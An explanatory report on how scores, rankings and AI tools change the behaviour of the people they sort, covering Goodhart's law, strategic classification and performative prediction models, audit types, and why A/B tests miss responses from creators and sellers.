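# Independent Evaluation of the Incentive Effects of Deployed AI and Algorithmic Systems

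## What an incentive effect is and who can assess it

Organisations use scores, rankings and AI tools to sort people and their work, and people who care about the result tend to change what they do. For example, call centre managers who want quick service often score agents on the average length of their calls. Some agents then shorten their calls by learning the common answers by heart, while others hang up on callers whose problems seem likely to take a long time. If an agent whose calls average six minutes starts to cut off one caller in ten after ten seconds, the average drops to five minutes and 25 seconds. The score improves by nearly 10%, but a tenth of the callers have to ring again.

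An *incentive effect* is a change in people's behaviour that occurs because a system rewards or penalises that behaviour, whether or not anyone intended it. The term is neutral, so it covers both learning the answers and hanging up. Call length is a *proxy metric*, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the organisation wants, which in this case is solved problems at a reasonable cost. *Gaming* means raising one's score without improving what the score should measure, so hanging up counts as gaming but learning the answers does not.

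None of this requires a faulty system. The call centre's clock can be exact to the second, men and women can get the same scores for the same work, and the records can be safe from tampering, but callers still get cut off. The system can pass an accuracy test, which compares its output with the facts, a bias test, which compares results between groups of people, and a security test, which checks for ways to break in. To find an incentive effect, someone has to watch what people do once they know, or guess, what the system rewards.

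Slee (2019), in *The incompatible incentives of private sector AI*, makes a general version of this argument. Slee borrows the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's phrase "an engine, not a camera" to describe how algorithms affect behaviour: people who care about how they are sorted respond when the sorting changes. Much of the debate over AI ethics, Slee writes, instead treats an algorithm as a camera and asks whether its picture is fair and faithful. How strongly people respond depends on how hard it is for them to change how they present themselves, how far the change moves the output, and how much the output matters to them. Formal models of strategic behaviour define these conditions precisely. Better accuracy does not remove the problem and could make it worse, because organisations rely more heavily on an algorithm that works well, which raises the stakes for everyone it sorts.

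Incentive effects are hard to detect in testing. Little depends on the output of a proof of concept or an early deployment, so few people respond to it, and the trouble appears only at scale. Slee offers no measurements for this, but the logic is hard to fault. For example, if call length doesn't affect anyone's bonus during a pilot, agents have no incentive to hang up on callers.

### Who responds

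People whom the designers did not have in mind often respond to a system's incentives. They may be users or anyone else the system scores. Slee takes an example from Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality*, a tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, that predicts child abuse and neglect. Contact with social services can raise a family's risk score, so some families feel they must withdraw from services that might help them.

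Content creators and sellers respond to whatever brings them an audience or a booking. On YouTube, makers of children's videos found by trial and error which titles and hashtags drew views, and by 2017 the writer James Bridle had reported at least 17 million versions of a single nursery-rhyme format. Johnny Tanner, whose channel YouTube later removed, recalled learning to "do whatever it took to please the algorithm". Airbnb said it wanted a community of ordinary people who occasionally share their homes, but its systems let hosts run several listings and rent them out 365 nights a year. The company expelled a thousand hosts in New York City only when the city threatened restrictions.

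Workers respond to scores that determine their pay or shifts, as the call-centre agents do. Uber drivers, for instance, had bonuses that depended on accepting a high share of trip requests.

Incentive effects are harder to judge when professionals use a tool's advice. The legal scholar Jennifer Raso found that caseworkers in Ontario's welfare system sometimes entered false data to get the decision they judged right. This is an incentive effect, because the software gave them a reason not to enter accurate data. It is not obviously gaming, since the caseworkers were trying to serve the system's purpose. An assessor who counted false entries would report misconduct, while one who looked at the decisions might conclude that the system worked only because of those entries.

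Competing firms can respond even to a score they dislike. Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied how the *US News and World Report* rankings affected American law schools. Employers used the rankings to identify good students, so students used them to choose schools, and a school that wanted strong applicants had to try to rank well.

### Four kinds of assessment

An *assessor* is any person or body that audits, validates or tests a system. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes outside scrutiny of the companies that build the most capable AI systems, divides assessment into evaluation and verification. Evaluation measures or characterises a system or an organisation, while verification confirms whether a particular claim is true. Sources use "audit" in different senses. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum's *Auditing algorithms*, a 2022 discussion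 paper from four UK regulators, applies it to everything from checking governance documents to inspecting a system's inner workings. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) reserves it for examinations in which the auditor has formal access and reaches a determination such as pass or fail. Four narrower terms avoid this ambiguity.

| Kind | Who does it | Usual access | What comes out |
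|---|---|---|---|
| Self-certification | The organisation that built or uses the system | Code, data, staff and live experiments | An internal approval, on the organisation's own evidence and judgement |
| Independent validation | People who did not build the model and do not gain from its approval, inside or outside the organisation | Close to full | A critical review of the model and its limits |
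| External audit | An outside body working to stated criteria | What the organisation grants or the law requires | A written opinion |
| Independent test | Researchers, journalists, regulators or others outside the organisation | Often only what a user sees; more with volunteers' data or legal powers | A direct measurement of the system or of people's responses |

Self-certification has one large advantage for assessing incentive effects. The organisation can change the system for some of its users, leave it alone for the rest, and compare how the two groups behave, which hardly anyone else can do. But as Brundage and colleagues observe, although company statements may draw on deep inside access, they lack the credibility of statements from people with no conflict of interest. The same proposal describes pressure on internal safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early to keep a launch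 on schedule.

In independent validation, people who did not build a system check it. The best-known example comes from banking, where guidance from US regulators, SR 11-7, suggested that the team reviewing a model be different from the team that developed or used it. In the call centre, a validator might be someone from another department who listens to a sample of the very short calls. Because the validator and the builder may still share an employer, the definition requires that validators not gain from approval.

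An external auditor needs agreed criteria, and the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum points out that without commonly agreed standards an audit can provide advice but no assurance. Even with agreed criteria, the auditor may satisfy them and miss the problem. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), a study of audits of DNA-analysis software, cites research showing that an audit can meet the requirements of New York City's law on automated hiring tools and still assess bias incompletely. If that can happen with bias, which the law explicitly covers, it can surely happen with incentive effects, which most criteria leave out. For example, an auditor whose criteria cover only timekeeping and record-keeping could give the call centre a clean opinion without examining its incentives.

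Independent assessors usually have poor access to the systems they test, though a regulator can demand more. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission inspected the algorithms of the hotel-comparison site Trivago and found that the ranking favoured hotels that paid Trivago higher commissions over those with the cheapest rates. This finding shows what the ranking rewarded, but whether hotels then raised their commissions has to be measured separately. An assessor has to establish both the reward and the response to demonstrate an incentive effect, and much otherwise careful work establishes only the reward.

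Outside researchers can also measure how people respond to a system. *Sociotechnical Audits* (Lam, Pandit and colleagues, 2023) recruited 244 paid participants, who installed a browser extension. In the first week, the researchers recorded the advertisements each participant received. In the second, they paired participants at random and swapped their advertisements, without any help from the advertising companies. Throughout, participants responded better to advertisements targeted at them than to their partner's, on measures including clicks, recognition and stated interest. But their response to their partner's advertisements improved after a week of seeing them, so familiarity may explain part of the effect that advertisers attribute to targeting. This is a response to exposure rather than to a reward, so it is not strictly an incentive effect, but the study shows that a team without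 inside access can alter what a system delivers and observe how people's responses change. The design could not show what advertisers would do if targeting stopped working.

Much of the literature classifies assessors by their contractual relationship with the developer. In *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), a first-party audit takes place inside the organisation that developed the system, a second-party auditor works under contract to it, and a third-party auditor has no contractual relationship with it. More independent auditors tend to have less access. *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023) notes that third-party auditors may have only public data, while first-party auditors see internal documents but face doubts about their independence. These labels are not used consistently. *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, a policy paper from the German Marshall Fund, a US think tank, describes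 the yearly audits under the EU's Digital Services Act as third-party, although the platforms hire the auditors.

### Questions for comparing cases

Evaluations as different as a laboratory test of a car's exhaust and an audit of a video feed can be compared by asking the same five questions: who measures, whose behaviour they measure, whether they do it before or after launch, who pays, and who can act on the result. The German Marshall Fund proposes a similar set for audits in general (who, what, when, why and how), but it doesn't include whose behaviour changes, which is the question most likely to expose a gap when evaluating incentive effects. For example, a call-centre manager who studies only agents' behaviour will see shorter calls but miss customers' repeat calls.

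An organisation can change a system's design most easily before launch, but people have not yet had a chance to respond to it. Evaluators can observe real responses only after launch, when any harm is also real. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Examining the Black Box*, a 2020 guide to assessment methods, also separates assessment before and after launch. In its scheme, a system's creators or commissioners assess its risks beforehand, and researchers and policymakers evaluate its effects on the population afterwards. It classed the later evaluation as a method established in public policy but new to algorithms. A single check after launch may not be enough. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as the system and its users change.

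Payment affects both what an assessor looks for and what the assessor is willing to write. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) warns that conflicts of interest can compromise outside audits of algorithms, as they have in audits of companies' environmental and social records. But even an honest auditor examines what the client has paid for, so if nobody commissions a study of how sellers or workers respond to the algorithm, the final opinion can be accurate but omit those responses.

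An assessment has little effect unless someone has the power to act on it. Facebook commissioned a civil rights audit in 2018 and received the final report in July 2020. The auditors were independent enough to call some of the company's decisions "significant setbacks for civil rights". Sheryl Sandberg, then chief operating officer, replied that Facebook would adopt more of their proposals but not all, and the German Marshall Fund notes that there was no mechanism to enforce any of them.

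Evaluators can also bring about change without formal authority. In the Gender Shades study, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published the error rates of three commercial face-analysis systems, which were highest for darker-skinned women. The researchers had no power over the companies. When Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test about a year later, all three companies had released new versions, and the error rate for that group had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Publicity seems to work when a flaw is embarrassing and cheap to fix. Incentive effects will often be harder to change this way, because the behaviour a system rewards may also be what earns its owner money.

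### What audits have covered so far

Most algorithm audits to date have looked at bias, transparency or documented controls, and few have measured whether the system changed people's behaviour. This is partly because algorithm audits remain closely connected to the social-science audit study. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021) recounts how such studies have for decades used experiments to measure discrimination in areas such as housing and employment. In a typical study, researchers send employers identical applications under different names. They can learn how a gatekeeper treats people this way without measuring how people then adapt to the gatekeeper.

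Reviews of algorithm audits show this pattern. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (Bandy, 2021) screened more than 500 papers and kept 62 audits of public-facing algorithms. Of these, 29 mainly concerned distortion, such as a search engine favouring certain news outlets, and 21 concerned discrimination. The review excluded nine papers because they studied human behaviour, mostly how people experience or perceive algorithms. This was reasonable for a review of machine behaviour, but the same rule would exclude almost any direct study of an incentive effect. Lam and colleagues (2023) found that most algorithm audits include no audit of users.

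Newer work covers more topics, but it still mostly studies AI systems rather than people's responses to them. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) scored 186 reports that developers issued with new models and 248 later sources, most of them from outsiders, on seven categories, including bias, privacy and environmental impact. It found that the developers' reporting was sparse and the outsiders' coverage was broader. The study deliberately excluded effects on people and society after deployment, so the outsiders' broader coverage provides little evidence about incentive effects. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) cites a finding that 57.3% of measures for responsible AI target the model and 3% target the full system, but people's responses are visible only at the level of the full system. Even the mandatory audits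 of large platforms in the EU follow a method from financial auditing that, according to *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026), treats the platform as static.

Evidence on incentive effects comes from platforms' own experiments, studies run through volunteers' browsers, research on warehouses and gig work, bank supervision, vehicle testing, and evaluations of how hospitals and doctors respond to payment rules. Much of it concerns systems that don't use AI, and little of it is called auditing.

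## How a score or ranking changes behaviour

Long before ranking algorithms existed, people noticed that measures become unreliable under pressure. Charles Goodhart, an economist who advised the Bank of England, drew this lesson from the trouble British authorities had with a new approach to monetary policy after 1971. He wrote in *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984) that any pattern found in past statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The American psychologist Donald Campbell, writing about how governments judge social programmes, argued that the damage also spreads beyond the measure. The more a society relies on a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it, and the more the indicator will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". If a call centre judges its staff by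 how short their calls are, Goodhart's law implies that short calls will stop being a sign of good service, and Campbell's law implies that the service itself will also get worse.

Most people know Goodhart's law in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's shorter wording, that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. The newsletter essay *trying to do something you probably shouldn't* points out that Goodhart can hardly have opposed targets in general, because he advised on the 1989 New Zealand law that began modern inflation targeting. *What Is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) explains the original wording more narrowly, as saying that a regularity can be real and still depend on the institutions in place when someone collected the data. For example, short calls may well have gone with good service as long as nobody's bonus depended on keeping calls short.

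Neither law predicts how far a measure will deteriorate, or whether people will respond by working better or by cheating. Economists and computer scientists have built models that do, but someone has to check the models' assumptions.

### Effort moves to what counts

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, discussed a dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of what the tests covered. In the model, a worker divides effort among several tasks, and the employer pays a fixed wage plus a rate for each task it can measure. The worker adds effort to a task until the extra pay no longer outweighs the burden of the extra effort.

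What happens to an unmeasured task depends on how the worker's costs interact. If an extra hour of drilling leaves a teacher with less energy for essays, a higher rate for drilling draws effort away from essays. If drilling made essays easier to teach, the same reward would help both. When the employer can measure drilling exactly but essays not at all, the best rate for drilling is

B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂/C₂₂)

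Here B₁ is the value of an extra unit of drilling, B₂ is the value of an extra unit of essay teaching, and the fraction is the amount of essay teaching that each extra unit of drilling displaces. The rate can be zero or negative even though drilling is useful in itself.

Holmstrom and Milgrom describe an extreme case of this, in which nobody can measure a builder's courtesy and attention to detail, but the job is worthless without them. If the builder has a single supply of effort to divide among these tasks, any bonus for finishing on time leads the builder to put all of it into finishing on time. The owner does better to pay a flat fee, provided the builder will do some work without a bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest that this is why home-remodelling contracts rarely reward punctuality, whereas it is commonly rewarded in commercial construction, where buyers can specify and monitor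 quality.

A small example shows how the same reasoning applies to a ranking. Suppose a creator on a social platform puts two ingredients into a post, substance (a) and provocation (b), at a cost in effort of (a² + b²)/2. The platform's ranking pays w₁a + w₂b, where w₁ and w₂ are the weights it gives to each ingredient. The creator maximises

w₁a + w₂b − (a² + b²)/2

An extra unit of substance earns the creator w₁ and takes effort a, so the creator stops at a = w₁. The same reasoning gives b = w₂. The post's true value to its readers is a − 0.5b. The platform then changes its weights (w₁, w₂) from (1, 0) to (1, 2).

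| | Post made under the old weights | Post made under the new weights |
|---|---|---|
| Substance (a) | 1 | 1 |
| Provocation (b) | 0 | 2 |
| Score, using the new weights | 1 | 5 |
| True value | 1 | 0 |

The score rises fivefold while the value falls to zero. What the creator has left after costs also rises, from 0.5 to 2.5, so creators would probably say they were pleased if surveyed.

An analyst who tested the change in advance by rescoring existing posts would miss all of this. The existing post contains one unit of substance and no provocation, because its creator had no reason to be provocative. Its score under the new weights is 1 × 1 + 2 × 0 = 1, the same as before, and its value is still 1. Rescoring a real archive, which would contain some provocative posts, would show those posts moving up the ranking, but it could not show creators making more of them. Facebook's 2018 ranking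 change was this general kind of reweighting.

In this version, the creator maintains substance and adds provocation, because work on one doesn't make the other harder. Holmstrom and Milgrom's competition for effort appears if the cost also includes ab/2, which makes each ingredient harder to produce as the other increases. Under the old weights, the creator still chooses a = 1 and b = 0. Under the new weights, the creator drops substance and chooses a = 0 and b = 2, which gives a score of 4 and a true value of −1.

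### When every response is gaming

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models the problem as a game between two players. "Jury" publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. "Contestant" sees the rule and may alter what Jury observes, at a cost that both know. For example, the number of books in a family's home predicts how well a child does at school, but if a school used it for admissions, parents could buy books that nobody reads. Acceptance is worth +1 to Contestant and rejection −1, so a Contestant who would otherwise be rejected makes a change whenever one that secures acceptance costs less than 2. Jury aims to classify people correctly as they were before they changed anything.

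Their main result concerns what they call separable costs, where the cost of a change is the cost of the end point minus a credit for the starting point. For example, someone who has 50 books and wants 100 pays only for the additional 50. For separable costs, an efficient algorithm can learn a rule whose accuracy is arbitrarily close to the best possible when people respond to the rule. For costs in general, even getting near the best accuracy is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

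Raising a pass mark to counter gaming can make a test more accurate but burden people who were already qualified. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) gives an example in which people with a true score of 50 or more are qualified. Suppose anyone can add up to two points to their score. A pass mark of 50 would let in people who started at 48 or 49. A pass mark of 52 keeps them out and restores perfect accuracy, but people who started at 50 or 51 now have to raise their scores to pass. An evaluator who looked only at the error rate would miss this burden.

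Hardt and colleagues also tested their method on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. It beat a standard classifier even with a small amount of gaming and a cost function that was only roughly right. This is encouraging, but they had to model the spammers' costs themselves. A more basic limit is that their model treats every change as gaming, so it can't account for a child who reads the new books and learns from them.

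### Which scores bring out real effort

*How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) models both good and bad responses to being scored. A student has a fixed amount of effort and can study, cheat on the test or copy homework answers. The teacher sees only a test mark and a homework mark. Suppose a unit of cheating adds 3 to the test mark, a unit of copying adds 3 to the homework mark, and a unit of studying adds 2 to both. If only one mark counted, the student would gain more by cheating or copying than by studying. But if the grade is the average of the two marks, studying adds 2 to it and cheating or copying adds only 1.5, so the student studies. With these numbers, studying raises the grade most as long as each mark makes up less than two-thirds of it.

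The general test is how much unwanted effort would raise both marks as much as one unit of studying does. Here it takes two-thirds of a unit each of cheating and copying, which is more than one unit in total. If cheating and copying each added 5 per unit, four-fifths of a unit in total would be enough, and no grading rule that rewards higher marks would get the student to study. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that if any such rule can induce a given pattern of effort, a simple weighted sum can too.

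This theorem is probably the most useful one here for an evaluator, because it distinguishes bad weights from bad measurements. An organisation can fix bad weights by changing them. If no weights work, a more sophisticated formula won't help either, and the organisation has to measure something new or make cheating harder. The creator example simplified the platform's problem by assuming that it could measure substance and provocation separately. A real platform measures things like comments, which both substance and provocation attract.

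How people respond to a score depends as much on how difficult their options are as on the scoring rule. In the model of *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025), people can improve, manipulate or do nothing. When improvement is easy, many of them improve. When it is hard enough, everyone who responds manipulates. The same score could therefore encourage workers to learn in a well-staffed call centre with good training, and to hang up on callers in one that offers no training.

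### Predictions that change what they predict

A bank that judges an applicant risky may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) sets out a general theory of such cases, in which the data depend on the model in use. An organisation that retrains on recent data is therefore partly learning the effects of its own earlier models.

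Perdomo and colleagues distinguish two kinds of model that an organisation might want, stable and optimal, which usually differ. A *stable* model has the lowest error of any model on the data that its own use produces, so retraining on that data gives back the same model. An *optimal* model has the lowest error when each candidate is judged on the data that its own use would produce.

"Performative Prediction" gives the example of a coin whose chance of landing heads depends partly on a visible sign, X, which is +1 or −1, and partly on the forecast. The forecaster chooses a value of θ and forecasts a chance of ½ + θX. The true chance is ½ + μX + εθX, where μ is the strength of the real signal and ε is how much the forecast affects the coin. The stable value of θ is μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal value is μ/(1 − 2ε).

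If μ and ε are both 0.2, the stable setting is 0.25. When X is +1, the stable model forecasts heads 75% of the time, which matches how often heads comes up. The optimal setting is about 0.33. That model forecasts heads 83% of the time when heads comes up only 77% of the time, yet its average squared error is lower, at 0.183 against 0.188, because its forecasts bias the coin more and so make it easier to predict.

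Neither kind of model is necessarily good for the people it scores. *Optimal* here refers only to prediction error, and a model can reduce its error by changing how people behave. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes a stable model as one that nobody can show to be suboptimal from the data it induces. If the bank's high rates cause the defaults it predicted, its model will still pass a new accuracy test. Detecting the problem requires finding out what similar borrowers would have done at a lower rate.

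Retraining is sure to settle only if the error function is smooth and strongly curved and the data do not shift too much when the model changes. Suppose all drivers avoid a road when the forecast chance of a jam is at least one half, and all use it when the forecast is lower. If the forecaster retrains on the latest outcome each time, the forecast will swing between 0 and 1 for ever. When people's response to the model is weak enough, retraining converges to a stable model that is close to the optimal one.

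The survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025) notes that this theory assumes people's data shift smoothly with the model, rather than deriving the shift from what people want. The theory doesn't require a list of what people can do, but an evaluator who uses it can learn that the data moved without learning whether people improved or gamed the score. In their own simulation, Perdomo and colleagues used real credit records but generated the applicants' reactions with a formula and assumed that changing an application had no effect on whether the person defaulted.

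*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), another survey, argues that this field does more than repackage Goodhart's law, and that seems right. Goodhart warned that a regularity tends to collapse under pressure, while models of performative prediction allow it to settle into a new one that may be better or worse. The models also explain why a score can remain useful if honest effort is the easiest way to raise it. Campbell's distortion of the underlying process is most likely where rewarded and unrewarded work compete for the same time and attention.

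### What creators can do, and what they know

Several recent papers apply this reasoning to creators and recommendation algorithms. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (Chen, Li and Preuss, 2026) models creators who want an audience and whose post quality is their ability multiplied by their effort. More exposure motivates more effort, which makes posts better. In this model, the most profitable algorithm shows viewers some posts that are not worth their time, because the exposure keeps creators working. It also produces an "attention cliff", where creators below a certain ability get no audience and those just above it get a substantial one.

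*Incentivizing High Quality Entrants When Creators Are Strategic* (Nguyen, 2025) studies a platform that shows each newcomer's work to a few users and promotes it if enough of them engage. A newcomer's incentive to improve depends on how much a small gain in quality raises the chance of promotion. Suppose the platform shows ten users work that engages 30% of viewers on average. Raising that rate to 31% adds about 2.6 percentage points to the chance of promotion if at least three viewers must engage, but only about 0.04 points if at least eight must. A platform that raises its threshold to get better work may therefore reduce most newcomers' incentive to improve.

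Both papers' conclusions depend on leaving gaming out of the model. In Chen and colleagues' model, effort can only raise quality. Nguyen says in a footnote that having the platform measure the outcomes rules out direct manipulation. In *Strategic Content Creation with GenAI*, Keinan and Ben-Porat (2025) study whether creators will let a platform's generative AI use their work. Their model combines quality, quantity, trendiness and expertise into a single number that they call quality. None of these models could have predicted the loss of value in the worked example, because none lets creators win attention by making posts worse. An evaluator who used one to approve a new ranking would be assuming that creators will not game it.

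*After One-Click Video* (Zou and Xu, 2026) includes creators who aim at the metric. The paper was prompted by a change in autumn 2026, when people began asking language models to write programs that draw explainer videos. Zou's team used to take five days to make a five-minute motion-graphics video and can now make three to five in a day. In the paper's toy model, new videos go through three rounds of trial viewing, and 5% of them are good. When the number of new videos triples, the top round still consists almost entirely of good ones. But if the makers of the extra videos design them to pass the trials, only about 7% of the videos in the top round are good.

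All the parameters in that model are illustrative. When Zou and Xu halved or doubled them one at a time, good videos became a minority at anywhere from about three to about forty times the original volume. The direction of the forecast stayed the same, but that range is too wide to be much help to a platform deciding whether it has a month or several years to prepare.

An unchanged ranking can have a different incentive effect when a behaviour it rewards becomes easier. In the worked example, suppose the weights are 1 on substance and 0.1 on provocation. The creator adds 0.1 units of provocation, and the post is worth 0.95. If a new tool cuts the effort of provocation to a tenth, the creator adds a full unit, and the value falls to 0.5. An approval that was sound last year may therefore no longer be justified.

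People also have to know, or guess, what the system rewards. Most work on strategic classification assumes that they know the rule exactly. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) assumes they have only shared beliefs about it, and finds that releasing some information can make the classifier more accurate even though it makes manipulation easier, because the right information helps qualified people pass without telling unqualified people enough to do the same. According to Hardt and colleagues, and to Kleinberg and Raghavan, keeping the rule completely secret is a poor defence against manipulation because outsiders can infer it from the system's decisions. Makers of children's videos on YouTube worked out roughly what the system rewarded in this way, by trial and error.

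### A procedure for an evaluator

An evaluator can use these ideas before a launch without solving any equations. The work begins with a list of everything people could do to change their score, including things the designers would rather not think about. For each action, the evaluator then estimates what it earns, what it costs the person who does it, and what it does for the organisation's real purpose. For a call centre that pays bonuses for short calls, the list might begin like this:

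| Action | Effect on the agent's average | Cost to the agent | Effect on callers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn the common answers | Falls slowly | Many hours of study | Faster help |
| Hang up on callers with hard problems | Falls at once | Almost none, unless someone checks | They have to ring again |
| Pass hard calls to another team | Falls at once | Almost none | A longer wait, perhaps a better answer |
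| Stay on the line to check that the fix worked | Rises | A smaller bonus | Fewer repeat calls |

The last row is easy to forget, because the score discourages something agents may already be doing. The two middle columns cover two of Slee's three conditions for a strong response, and the size of the bonus determines whether the third is met.

The evaluator next applies Kleinberg and Raghavan's test by checking whether some mixture of unwanted actions could match the wanted one on every measure with less effort. If call length is the only measure, hanging up shortens calls with much less effort than learning the answers. Adding the share of callers who ring back changes this, because learning the answers improves both measures, while hanging up shortens calls but makes more callers ring back. Passing calls on remains attractive unless the new measure tracks callers from one team to the next.

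Most of the entries will be guesses, so the evaluator should vary them, as Zou and Xu did. If hanging up remains the best choice whether the chance of getting caught is 1% or 20%, the forecast is fairly safe. If the best choice changes somewhere in between, the organisation needs to find out how often supervisors really catch people. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) considers a designer with a similar problem, who knows neither people's costs nor their true characteristics, both of which can differ from person to person. The designer has to learn by trying rules and seeing how people respond.

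Data are also needed to show which actions are missing from the list, how quickly people discover them and what the results are worth. In the worked example, the harm of 0.5 units per unit of provocation was an assumption. Someone who thought provocation started useful conversations might value each unit at +0.5. That person would calculate from the same behaviour that the new weights raise the value of a post from 1 to 2, and would approve them. A good experiment could measure how much provocation creators add, but evidence about readers would be needed to tell whether it harms them.

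## What internal experiments measure and miss

An organisation that runs a system can use an *A/B test* instead of relying on a model's forecast. The test gives randomly chosen users a new version of the system and compares them with the rest. A/B tests measure users' reactions well, but they can miss a *supply-side response*, which is a change in what creators, sellers or workers produce.

### An A/B test step by step

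In December 2022, a large Asian short-video platform tested the effect of showing viewers fewer videos by small creators (those with under a thousand followers). Hu, Huang and Zhang analysed the results in *Viewer Traffic Allocation for Small Creator Development*.

The platform randomly assigned about 4.5 million viewers to a treatment group and 9.1 million to a control group. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, even in ways nobody recorded, so any difference beyond chance comes from the treatment. For treated viewers, the platform removed half of small creators' videos from the pool its recommender could choose from. The metric was total watch time over the eleven-day test, and treated viewers watched 0.33% more than control viewers. With groups of this size, chance could plausibly account for about 0.29 percentage points either way, so the rise was probably real.

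The last step is to apply a launch rule, ideally one that the organisation fixed in advance. If the rule were to launch any change that raises watch time by more than chance could explain, the platform would hide half of small creators' videos from everyone.

The platform had more than 300 million daily users, so hiding half of small creators' videos from 4.5 million viewers probably reduced those creators' views by less than 1%, which few would have noticed. Launching the change to all users would reduce their views by about half. The test measured how viewers like a feed with fewer videos from small creators, but not what those creators would do after losing half their views.

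### Why a small test leaves creators unmoved

To predict the effect of a launch from this comparison, the platform has to assume that treating one person does not change the outcome for anyone else. Statisticians call this the stable unit treatment value assumption, and they call violations of it *interference*. Supply-side responses cause interference because what one viewer sees depends on what creators make, which depends on how many other viewers are under the new ranking.

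Suppose a new ranking gives provocative posts 20% more reach among treated viewers, and a creator's audience is spread evenly across the platform. The creator will switch to a provocative style only if doing so raises total reach by more than 5%. If the platform treats 1% of viewers, switching raises total reach by 1% × 20% = 0.2%, so the creator doesn't switch. At full launch, switching raises total reach by 20%, so the creator does.

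A small test of a new ranking compares two groups of viewers, both of whom see posts made under the old ranking. This is better than rescoring an archive because real viewers react to the new order, but like rescoring, it doesn't measure how people would change what they post under the new ranking.

A larger test does not close the gap. Once treated viewers make up more than a quarter of the audience, the creator has a reason to switch, because 25% × 20% = 5%. But the creator posts in one style for everybody, so the control group also sees provocative posts, though less often. If provocation makes viewers unhappy, both groups become unhappier, and comparing them misses much of the harm. The share treated also matters for ordinary market competition. Li and Zhao (2021), in *Interference, Bias, and Variance in Two-Sided Marketplace Experimentation*, found that the share that minimizes bias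 can make the estimate noisier.

Interference can also pass through the ranking algorithm. *Estimating Treatment Effects under Algorithmic Interference* (2024) describes how treated viewers' engagement with a post changes the signals that determine how many control viewers see it.

### Designs that give creators a reason to respond

One remedy is to randomise creators instead of viewers, applying the new ranking to some creators' posts wherever they appear. A treated creator who switches to provocative posts then gains the full 20%, even if the test includes only 1% of creators. This is harder to build. Each viewer still gets a single feed, so the platform has to rank treated and control posts with different models and then merge them, as *Producer-Side Experiments Based on Counterfactual Interleaving Designs for Online Recommender Systems* (2023) explains. Treated posts may also displace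 control posts, and the gap between the groups then overstates the effect of a launch.

The best side of a platform to randomise depends on which side is scarce. *Experimental Design in Two-Sided Platforms* (Johari and Li, 2020) shows that, in its model, randomising customers gives an unbiased estimate when listings are plentiful and customers are scarce. Randomising listings gives a biased one, because the listings compete for the same few customers. When listings are scarce, the reverse holds. On a social platform, posts are plentiful and attention is scarce, so this result seems to favour randomising viewers, but that design misses changes in what creators make. A platform may well need both kinds of experiment.

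A platform can deal with competition between creators by splitting off whole submarkets. It assigns, for example, 10% of creators and 10% of viewers to each arm of the test, and viewers see only posts by creators in their own arm. The same ranking then applies to a creator's whole audience and to the creator's rivals.

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Isolation*, measured how much viewing time this design loses by running it on a large content platform with no treatment. Viewers who could see only 10% of creators spent 12.3% less time on new and little-known posts than viewers who could see 70%. In a cell with 2% of creators and 2% of viewers, the loss was 29.8%. Losses across the whole feed were about a tenth as large. In a real test the loss is equal in both arms, so most of it cancels out, but the platform learns how its ranking works in a market with fewer creators than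 the real one.

Isolation also reduced how much creators posted. Those in the 10% cell submitted 2.4% fewer posts than creators who could reach 70% of the audience, and those in the 2% cell submitted 3.6% fewer. Shen and colleagues estimate that each arm would need 47% of all creators and viewers to keep the loss of view time to 5%, so the platform could run only one such test at a time.

Some markets already divide into clusters that have little effect on one another, such as countries, languages or groups of similar holiday lets. *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Pricing Experiments* (Holtz, 2020) compared randomising individual Airbnb listings with randomising clusters of similar listings. If a treated flat becomes more expensive, some guests book the untreated flat next door, and comparing the two flats counts the same booking as a loss for the first and a gain for the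 second. The paper estimated that 32.60% of the effect measured on individual listings was due to this interference.

Whether a cluster test elicits a supply-side response depends on how much of a creator's audience lives in the treated cluster. In the example, a creator with 80% of viewers there turns provocative because it brings a 16% gain, while a creator with 10% there would gain only 2% and doesn't change. Cluster tests also reduce statistical precision, because a test across 40 countries has only 40 units to compare, however many people live in them.

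In a *switchback* test, the platform turns the new ranking on and off for a whole market, perhaps week by week, and compares the periods. Everyone gets the new ranking at once, but one week can affect the next. A creator who expects the ranking to be on half the time expects 10% more reach from provocation, which outweighs the 5% loss. That creator will probably keep the same style in the off weeks, so the comparison will miss the change. Shen and colleagues recommend switchbacks only where the market is stable over time. Switchbacks suit responses that start and stop quickly, such as a driver's decision to accept a trip.

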